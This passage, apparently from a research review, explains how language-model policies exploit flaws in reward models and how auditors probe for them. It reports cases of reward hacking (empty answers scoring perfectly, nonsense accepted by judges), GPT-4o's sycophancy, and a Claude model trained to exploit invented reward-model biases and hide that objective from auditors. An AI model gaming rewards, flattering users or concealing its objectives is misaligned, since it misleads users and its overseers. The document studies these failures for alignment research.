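In the earlier example, the right and wrong answers both start with an advantage of 0.5, but the wrong one is four times as common. According to the equation, right answers first rise slightly, to almost 11 per cent, and then decline. By the time clumsy answers are down to 12 per cent, right answers are at 9 per cent and wrong ones at 79 per cent. The odds of right to wrong, which stayed at 1 to 4 with the penalty, have by then fallen to 1 to 9, and they are about 1 to 30 when only 1 per cent of answers are clumsy.

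This limits the conclusion, though it is consistent with the theorem's statement about average advantages. In the simulation by Nair and colleagues, a single number controls how often join errors occur, independently of everything else in the query. When average advantages are equal, training has no tendency to raise or lower this number. If each response has its own number instead, training still favors whichever response is more common, even with equal advantages.

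Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often the response occurs, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the example, right and wrong answers would end up at 50 per cent each. Like GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, this evens out the probabilities of responses in an indifference set without using information about which are right.

They call the collapse onto a few responses inevitable, which seems too strong for tied responses. As the average reward approaches the maximum, the advantages approach zero and the drift slows. A real policy also uses the same weights for all responses instead of a separate number for each, so a change to one response affects others.

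### Does the policy forget the difference?

Li and colleagues tested what happens in networks with shared weights. They trained small transformers to predict sequences produced by a process with two hidden variables, then rewarded the models for choosing a symbol from the right class, which depended only on the first variable. Each class contained two symbols, and the second variable determined which one the model tended to choose before the reward was introduced. The reward was the same for either symbol, much as a reward model might give the same score to two equally correct wordings even when one suits the context better.

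With β at 0.04 or higher, the trained policies kept their original preferences between tied symbols almost exactly, as the formula predicts. Without the penalty, they first strengthened these preferences and then settled on one symbol per class, whatever the context. With GRPO, the outcome changed at a β somewhere between 0.003 and 0.02.

The collapse was even more complete when Li and colleagues computed the exact gradient, so sampling noise didn't cause it. Repeated runs from the same starting model nearly always collapsed to the same symbol, which suggests that small asymmetries in the starting network decide the outcome. The winning symbol matched the model's original average preference in only five of nine cases, so it wasn't simply the more common one.

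Two Qwen language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, drifted in the opposite direction from the small transformers, and Li and colleagues don't know why. Without the penalty, the language models kept responding to the context but exaggerated their preferences, multiplying the log-odds by ten to twenty. At a factor of ten, a 60–40 preference becomes about 98–2. With the penalty, the preferences grew at first and then returned to their original values.

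After the collapse, when the small transformers had stopped using the second variable, a linear probe could still recover most of the information about it from their activations. The models lost any of this information only in a stress test with ten times as many steps and strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks any weights that training doesn't maintain. Even then, they lost only a part that neither the reward nor the prediction of the next symbol depended on.

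Information that survives training can still be hard to use. Li and colleagues froze the trained networks and trained a new output layer to predict the second variable. This took 154 to 244 steps with the original models, 233 to 432 after training with the penalty, and at least 943 after training without the penalty. Some runs without the penalty hadn't succeeded after 2,000 steps.

If larger models behave the same way, a policy could keep representing the difference between a right answer and a convincing wrong one after its answers have stopped depending on that difference. Finding the difference in the policy's activations would then be weak evidence that it affects the policy's behavior. But these experiments used artificial sequences and a choice of a single symbol, so the size of the effect in ordinary chatbot training is unknown.

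### Are ignored features driven to extremes?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a stronger claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), writing that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model people as caring about several attributes of the world and always wanting more of each. The attributes all depend on a limited resource, so once it is used up, more of one attribute means less of another. An AI system optimizes a reward that depends on only some of the attributes. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value.

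The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has reached its final state and an attribute missing from the reward is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute a little frees some of the resource, which the system can use to raise an attribute that does count. This increases the reward, so the state wasn't final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. If the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to a peak of 20, at 5, 5, 5 and 5, and then falls to 14.1, at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0.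 Optimizing the incomplete reward helps at first but eventually leaves people worse off than before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss has no limit. Roughly, people must value each further gain in the rewarded attributes less and less relative to the resources it uses, and an attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall far enough.

The proof depends on competition for a shared resource. Caveats in a chatbot's answer take up space, so if answers have a maximum length and the reward counts examples but not caveats, training will tend to replace caveats with examples. Two synonyms of equal length take up the same space, so this argument gives no reason to expect either to take over. An unnecessary join in a database query doesn't reduce the reward the query can get, so the reward doesn't push training to remove it, even though people would like it removed.

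It also matters how hard the system optimizes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that Russell's claim is plausible when the rewarded variables have to reach unusual values but less obvious when ordinary ones are enough. A system that has to make 15 widgets may have little reason to disturb anything else. But if its reward is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, the expected reward is

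−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

so the system also gains by eliminating every random variation in v. The post argues that this could still require an extreme degree of control.

A reward model for text has no obvious target score, and higher is always better, so training keeps pushing past ordinary scores. KL regularization restrains this push. At the optimum, every response that was possible before training is still possible, and responses with tied scores keep the same odds relative to each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a stricter rule, which holds all attributes missing from the reward at their starting values, would prevent the harm in their model. KL regularization is less strict, and in the example with three answers it preserved the odds between the tied right and wrong answers but let the share of wrong answers rise from 40 to 70 per cent.

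### How far apart should scores be?

Training can also be very slow with a reward model that ranks every response correctly, if the scores are too close together. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low reward variance, which means that the policy's own responses to a prompt get similar scores. If a policy's likely responses all get almost the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

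Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores. It also implies that the same reward model can work well for training one policy and poorly for training another, because the two policies give different responses.

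The main experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and took ArmoRM as the true reward. Five trained reward models ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, but their reward variance was between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth reward model always agreed with ArmoRM's ranking, but the researchers had squeezed its scores together until the variance was 0.11. The true reward rose much more slowly with this accurate model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the inaccurate models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under inaccurate models and could then fall.

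Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward after one pass, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from only a handful of reward models.

This seems to conflict with the finding that score differences between equally good responses do harm. Viswanathan and colleagues answer that variance in scores helps the policy learn when the responses differ in quality, but leads it to learn something irrelevant when they are equally good.

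Suppose a question has four possible answers: one long and right, one short and right, one long and wrong, and one short and wrong. One reward model gives the right answers 1 point and the wrong ones 0. Another gives the long answers 1 and the short ones 0. The reward variance is 0.25 in both cases, but training with the first model makes the policy favor right answers, while training with the second makes it favor long ones.

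The experiments by Razin and colleagues can't separate these two kinds of variance very well, because they used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. ArmoRM can score equally good answers differently, as it did in the Wimbledon example, so some of the improvement in "true reward" may have come from the policy learning to produce answers that ArmoRM scores higher but that are no better.

The training algorithm can also enlarge small gaps in the reward model's scores. Standard GRPO divides the advantages in each group of responses by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Four equally good answers with scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 then get the same advantages as four answers with scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a hidden preference causes those tiny differences, the policy learns it as strongly as it would if the gaps were large. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so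 near-ties have little effect, but the policy then learns slowly from a reward model that gives right and wrong answers similar scores.

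## What do documented cases of reward hacking show?

Documented cases of reward hacking range from small experiments to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Most involve a hidden preference, and some involve a blind spot. In several cases, a fairly simple probe before training would have revealed the problem.

### An empty sentence with a perfect score

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. The only reward came from a process reward model, either Qwen's with 7 billion parameters or Skywork's with 1.5 billion. They also tracked how many final answers were right.

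With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within the first 100 steps, while accuracy fell to 0 per cent. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and answered only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

This happens because the reward from Qwen's model is the lowest score of any step in the solution. An answer that consists only of the opening sentence has one step, and that step contains no errors, so the answer scores as high as a flawless proof.

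Using the lowest step score as the reward also implicitly favors writing as little as possible, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If each step of a correct ten-step solution scores between 0.92 and 1.0, the solution's reward is 0.92, which is lower than the reward for an empty sentence.

Scoring that sentence by itself as the solution to a few problems would have exposed the flaw. Tiwari and colleagues had tried eight edits on the same reward model, but none of them removed steps from a solution, so they didn't reveal it.

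### How much of the gain is style?

With the Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never got above 3 or 4 per cent. Here the policy did write solutions, which were elaborate but nearly always wrong.

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the reward had risen because of the mathematics or the wording. They took the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, reworded them without changing the mathematics, and scored them again.

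| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |
| After training, original wording | 0.641 |

Training raised the average by 0.395 points. Rewording removed 0.169 points (43 per cent) of that gain, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style. They call the remaining 0.226 points the content component.

"Content" seems the wrong name for the 57 per cent of the gain that survives rewording, because almost all the answers are wrong. Rewording preserves the mathematics, but it can also preserve the number and order of the steps and how ambitious the solution looks, any of which could raise the score without improving the reasoning. Checking whether individual steps were right more often than before training would give a better idea of how much of this gain comes from better reasoning.

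The 43 per cent is also somewhat uncertain, because rewording might slightly lower the score of any solution, and the comparison didn't include reworded solutions from the untrained policy to measure this. The effect is probably small, since rewording ordinary solutions lowered Skywork's score by only 0.02 on average in the earlier edit tests. But those tests used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, and the training run used the smaller one.

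If the smaller model is similar in this respect, rewording affected the scores of the trained policy's solutions about eight times as much as those of ordinary solutions. A reward model can therefore seem indifferent to wording when an auditor tests it on ordinary text, but still reward certain wording in the unusual text that a policy produces after a few hundred training steps. Invariance probes are worth repeating on the policy's own responses during training.

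The low accuracy is only partly due to the reward model. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters can solve hardly any AIME problems, so there were very few right answers to reinforce.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A later experiment suggests that the difficulty of the problems matters a great deal. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained the same small Qwen policy on easier mathematics problems, with a language-model judge that accepts or rejects each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Some judges of this kind accept nonsense. One accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 63 per cent of problems, and the words "Thought process:" on 61 per cent. This is another blind spot, because an accepted brace earns the same reward as a right answer.

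Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns. Before each run, they measured how often the judge accepts a pattern and how often the starting policy writes it, and multiplied the two:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted

At 256 responses per step, a policy that uses a pattern 2 per cent of the time produces it about 5 times per step. If the judge accepts the pattern 60 per cent of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3 rewarded responses per step.

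In 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, the policy learned to exploit one of the patterns. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. Exploitation also began sooner when exposure was higher, taking roughly half as many steps when exposure was twice as high.

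A list of a judge's blind spots isn't enough to predict how they will affect training, and the judge's accuracy is even less useful for this. One judge correctly graded 97.9 per cent of the policy's ordinary answers, while the model it was built from correctly graded 93.3 per cent. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one.

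In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a fixed rule and recorded a prediction of which pattern the policy would exploit instead. Three of the four predictions were right. The results suggest that a developer who patches only the most obvious flaw should expect the policy to exploit another.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of scores in each group, so if the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, each accepted one gets an advantage of

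√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The judges accepted about 20 per cent of responses to hard problems early in training, which gives an advantage of 1.9, and about 65 per cent of responses to easy ones, which gives 0.7. Training therefore reinforces the same brace much more strongly when right answers are rare.

It probably also helps that one brace works for every problem, while the policy has to work out each right answer separately. These runs had no KL penalty, which would have preserved the odds between two responses with equal rewards.

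Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them, because the original policy hardly ever produced any. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses contained one of the 14 patterns, and three runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, but exposure also correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in all six further runs, where only two patterns were planted, in 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. These results provide good evidence about which known flaw a policy will exploit first once it has begun to produce it, but little about how policies come across flaws that nobody has listed.

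### "Okay" and "galactic"

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reward models trained on preference pairs to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two open-ended tasks. The Qwen model replied to patients in counseling conversations, scored by a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and wrote short stories, scored by one trained on readers' preferences.

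In both tasks the reward kept rising, while scores on an outside benchmark rose at first and then fell. Over the same period, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, and nearly all the stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

Starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but it becomes a problem when most replies do it. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that. Probing single responses would not reveal the harm either, but one could still find its cause by scoring the same replies with and without "Okay".

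That comparison would also separate two explanations that a count of how often a word appears can't distinguish. The reward model may have a hidden preference for "Okay", or it may be indifferent, and the policy may have settled on one of several tied openings, as small transformers did in experiments by Li and colleagues.

One change occurred in text that the reward model never receives. The policy writes out some reasoning before each story, and the reward model scores only the story. The share of these reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, still grew from 1 to 59 per cent. Since the reward can't depend directly on the reasoning, this habit must have spread along with something else that training reinforced, or by drift.

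To counter this, Baldo and colleagues look for such patterns during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses, labeled by whether they scored above or below their group's average, and describes a suspicious pattern that the reward seems to encourage. The pattern goes on a list, and from then on a judge checks every response for all the listed patterns and subtracts half a point for each one it finds. Patterns that no longer occur are removed from the list.

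| Training | Counseling, best | Counseling, steps 150–200 | Stories, best | Stories, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties raised the benchmark scores and mostly prevented the later decline, even though they lowered the reward model's scores. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the counseling benchmark, which might have favored the method, but the penalized policy also scored much higher with a different grader.

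They also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so and retraining it. In each added pair, the preferred reply had none of the patterns they had found and the rejected reply had at least one. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. A policy trained on the repaired model again drove up the reward while its benchmark score fell, this time mostly by using different patterns. This was one repair in one task, but it suggests that removing the hidden preferences an audit finds doesn't make a reward model safe to optimize.

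### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented hidden preference in a commercial chatbot: the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but a few months later GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more.

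Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs containing either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

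Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks have both higher scores and more goblins. But these weren't counterfactual pairs, because two outputs for one task can differ in many ways. A playful answer is more likely to mention a goblin, and a reward for playfulness should also score it higher. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would show how much the word itself affected the score. The 76.2 per cent figure also doesn't measure how large the differences in score were.

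The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. Yet as mentions increased with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other, and thinks a feedback loop then strengthened it, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and there were also suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

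GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex's prompt.

An automated search like the one by Wang and colleagues could plausibly have found the preference for goblins, which nobody would have put on a hand-made list of biases to test. But the search would only have shown that one reward favored goblins under one set of instructions, where a few goblins do little harm. Predicting that they would spread to the rest of ChatGPT and to the next model would have required following the policy through training.

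### Flattery in GPT-4o

In an earlier and more serious episode, on April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of what caused the sycophancy. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Such ratings are often useful but can favor agreeable answers. The new reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

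Adding rewards together can create a preference that the original mixture didn't have. Suppose the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the user ratings add 1.5. If the ratings have a weight of w and the primary reward a weight of 1 − w, flattery changes the total by

1.5w − (1 − w) = 2.5w − 1

In this invented example, flattery lowers the combined reward when w is below 0.4 and raises it when w is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, flattery does not change the combined reward, although it changes both of its parts. An auditor therefore has to test the combined reward at the weight that will be used in training.

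OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the release:

- Its standard evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good, but none of those required before a release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off.

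The company went with the users' reactions over the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor check on this update because they also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in the test.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. According to *New York Times* reporting summarized by the technology news site The Decoder, the team responsible for the model's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version had reportedly won the A/B tests because people came back to it more often.

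The update may not be the full explanation either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

Among these cases, a known probe would most obviously have helped in this one. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question with and without the user's opinion and see whether the answer changes, much as Fein and colleagues did with reward models. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should definitely have had tests for sycophancy. OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process.

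### A model that exploits biases it has only read about

None of these policies needed any information about reward models. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. A policy can begin its replies with "Okay" simply because training reinforced that opening.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that seeks reward, to find out whether auditors could detect it. They invented 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that describe these biases as real research findings. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them, using fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement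 learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases.

The trained model also exploited the other five much more often than before. One of these was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself.

The simulated reward model was indifferent to these five behaviors. An auditor who scored a poem with and without such a stanza would have gotten the same score. The behavior spread anyway, because the model had been trained on made-up documents in which reward models rate it highly. Without those documents, the same training produced far less of it. So even a complete audit of the reward model would have missed this effect. Real training data also contain plenty of research on reward model biases, so the setup isn't entirely artificial, but these documents were written for the experiment and all described the same list.

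Marks and colleagues also trained the model to hide what it was doing, then gave it to four teams of auditors who didn't know how it had been made.

| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder, and starting the model's replies for it | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Starting the model's replies for it, then searching the data for keywords | 10 |
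| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Didn't find it | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all found the made-up documents, which accounted for 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data they received. Team 1's researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviors, looked at which autoencoder features became active, and found one for reward-model biases. Team 3 started the model's replies with a fake private note about what it should remember not to mention, then let the model continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and the invented study. Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviors.

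The result is encouraging for developers who can search their own training data, but much less so for outside auditors. With four teams of different sizes and backgrounds, we can't tell which technique is best. Marks and colleagues point out that the audit may also have been unusually easy for the first three teams, because the secret was spelled out in the data. When a policy picks up a habit by trial and error, as with goblins or "Okay", there is no such document to find.

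*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) confirmed some of this with a public model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the same made-up documents. The replication replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs of high-reward and low-reward responses without running a reward model. The model again exploited the biases held out of training. When the researchers fine-tuned it only on high-reward responses, it exploited those biases less than before.

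A related result replicated less clearly. Both groups gave their model several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, and then asked about a different article. Marks and colleagues' model often acted on the new bias, such as by adding a pointless block of code, and did so more when the article attributed the bias to reward models than when it attributed it to another group, such as mathematicians. That difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model showed only a small difference, within the margin of error. The evidence that such a model adopts whatever behavior it is told reward models rate highly is therefore stronger for Marks and colleagues' model than for the Llama model.

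After training to conceal its behavior, the copy hid it better than Marks and colleagues' original model did. It almost never mentioned reward-model biases when another model questioned it, even if that model had a description of the biases. Two indirect techniques, including having the model write the user's side of the conversation, had still worked on a small share of attempts with the original, but they failed on the copy.

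Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model and found a single feature that became active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding a country's population in parentheses, using needless decimals or recommending a movie. The feature also responded to the made-up documents. In the ordinary Llama model, however, it responds mainly to scientific and technical text, so an auditor who found it might not have guessed what it meant. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test this with a team of auditors.

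## What can equal scores not tell us?

Anyone with access to a reward model can check that it gives two responses the same score. It is much harder to establish whether the tie is a mistake or how it will affect training.

### Whether a tie is a fault

In the invented example about the capital of Australia, "Canberra." received the same score as both "The capital is Canberra." and "Sydney". An auditor can't tell from the scores alone that the first tie is harmless and the second is a blind spot, so the audit also needs a judge who knows the answer.

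The judge's mistakes then affect the result. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 tied pairs, 20 of which differ in worth, and the judge is wrong about 10 per cent of pairs. The judge will flag 18 of the 20 blind spots but also 98 of the 980 harmless ties, so fewer than one in six of the flagged pairs is a real blind spot.

Sending the 116 flagged pairs to another judge with the same error rate would leave about 26, of which 16 are real. This works only if the two judges make unrelated mistakes, and language models with similar training probably don't. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, which is a better option.

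When competent people disagree about which of two responses is better, no program can settle whether a reward model is wrong to score them equally. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses with the same rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks rather than carelessness. If two replies to a patient get the same score, and psychiatrists of different schools would rank them in opposite orders, calling the tie a blind spot means siding with one school.

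People may also be unable to rank two options, such as a funny eulogy and a solemn one. If the two were exactly equal, correcting a small slip in the funny one should make it the better one, but often the person is just as undecided as before. No single score can represent this. If the two eulogies tie exactly, any correction that raises one score breaks the tie. Treating close scores as ties doesn't help, because the corrected eulogy would then also tie with its uncorrected version, which everyone agrees is worse.

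### Indifferent raters and inattentive ones

Even when a tie is clearly a fault, the score doesn't show what caused it. The reward model may be insensitive to the difference between the responses, or another difference may offset it, and inspecting the model's weights isn't a reliable way to tell which. The training labels are also ambiguous, because raters who split evenly may have found the responses equally good or may not have looked closely enough.

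Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". A fluent answer with a subtle error is an example of the hidden kind. Xing models the raters' choice between responses a and b as

log-odds of choosing a = default + attention × (worth of a − worth of b)

Here, a response's worth is how good a rater would judge it to be after careful thought. Attention is a number, zero or greater, that determines how much the difference in worth affects the vote. The default is a rater's lean towards one response for reasons other than worth, such as its format or its position on the screen.

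Here are four invented explanations for the same 50–50 vote. The last column gives the vote each one predicts if the raters' attention rises to 1 and their default stays the same.

| Worth of a minus worth of b | Attention | Default | Share choosing a | Share choosing a with attention at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 50% | 73% |
| −2 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 27% |

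More votes from the same raters can't separate these explanations, because all four predict the same split forever. Xing proves that this holds for any voting pattern. Choose any worths and any levels of attention, and the data will fit perfectly if the default for each pair is

default = log-odds − attention × difference in worth

Comparison data alone can't separate the effects of worth, attention and defaults in raters' choices. Even if 88 per cent of raters choose a over b, b could still be better.

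The proof allows a wide range of alternatives, since each pair of responses can have its own default and its own level of attention. In practice, a bias towards long answers probably affects many pairs in much the same way, and an auditor who assumes this can estimate the bias. Assuming that all defaults are zero also helps, because the majority then always favors the better response, although the size of the majority still doesn't show how much better that response is. The votes can't confirm either of these assumptions about the raters.

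A better reply is to collect something besides votes. The last column of the table shows why more time for each comparison, or an assistant that points out possible errors, could help distinguish between the explanations. Xing suggests experiments of this kind and uses data from a perceptual task to illustrate how response times and eye movements can add information. Buying more labels instead is expensive because, when attention is low, the number of votes needed to tell which response is better grows with the inverse square of attention. A tenth of the attention therefore requires about a hundred times as many votes.

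Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose A over B and A over C 60 per cent of the time, but they choose B over C 88 per cent of the time because the difference between those two is easy to see. Most raters prefer the better response in every pair. But with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, with scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B's high win rate over C raises its fitted score, even though the rate is high because the comparison was easy.

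No single set of scores can fit all the votes that follow this pattern, much as with the cyclic preferences that Dong and colleagues described. Xing therefore looked for the same misfit in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Among 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, while sampling noise would produce 2.5 per cent on average (p = 0.008). The excess was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer takes effort.

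This fits the theory but, as Xing acknowledges, doesn't establish that attention is the cause. Pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create cycles. The analysis leaves out the 31 per cent of comparisons that voters called a tie, which would have been the most interesting for a study of indifference.

### Rewritten pairs rarely differ in one thing

The language models that write counterfactual pairs also tend to tidy up other things in the text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by changing whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them so that they no longer started with one.

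One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some" and, without being asked, corrected the typos. The new version scored −5.6. The typos are the obvious cause of the 2-point difference, but someone using this pair to measure the effect of starting with a vowel would attribute the difference to the vowel.

The correction is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the first rewrite, the clean version, back into one that starts with a vowel, "It was great to see some", which also scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites' scores is zero, which is the right answer.

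To see why this works, suppose the score is a sum A + E, where A depends on the attribute and E on everything the rewriter changes by accident. The original and its rewrite differ in both parts. The rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite have both been through the rewriter, so their accidental parts cancel on average and only the difference in A remains. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average effect under two assumptions:

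- The accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.
- They add to the score separately, so that a typo costs the same with or without the attribute.

In the vowel test, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of reviews with and without the attribute both drifted further below zero as the researchers added more typos. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. The method is also cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

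Rewriting errors matter just as much when a probe finds no effect. If a reward model takes 2 points off for hedging, a rewriter that adds a hedge and also fixes typos worth 2 points leaves the score unchanged, and the model seems indifferent to hedging.

The double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length for leading reward models than plain comparisons did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive measurement. That is hard to extend to every reward model, since Fein and colleagues found that padding a correct solution helped it win with the older DeBERTa model. The first assumption also looks doubtful for length. A rewriter usually shortens a text by removing facts and lengthens it by adding words or inventing details, so the accidental changes depend on the direction of the rewrite.

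There is no objective test of whether a rewrite changed only what it should, so Reber and colleagues rely on reading samples. The correction works only on average, so it doesn't guarantee that the texts in any particular pair differ only in the intended way.

### What a clean probe covers

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 randomly chosen pairs and finds no blind spot. The failure rate for pairs of that kind is very probably below 0.3 per cent, but that could still mean up to 3,000 failures in a million pairs. The test doesn't limit the failure rate for other kinds of text, since a reward model's behavior can depend on the topic, as Wang and colleagues found with lists. Scoring thousands of points between two representations adds little coverage, because many of those points correspond to no text.

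Training makes this worse, because it can turn a very rare response into a common one. Suppose a policy gives some odd response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 0.4 points above everything else. If β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original policy, is 0.04, training multiplies the odds of that response by e^10, or about 22,000. The response then makes up 69 per cent of the policy's output. An audit of 1,000 samples from the original policy has a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

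### Identical audits, different outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no audit of the reward model, however thorough, can establish what training will produce, even if the auditor knows the true worth of every response in the audit.

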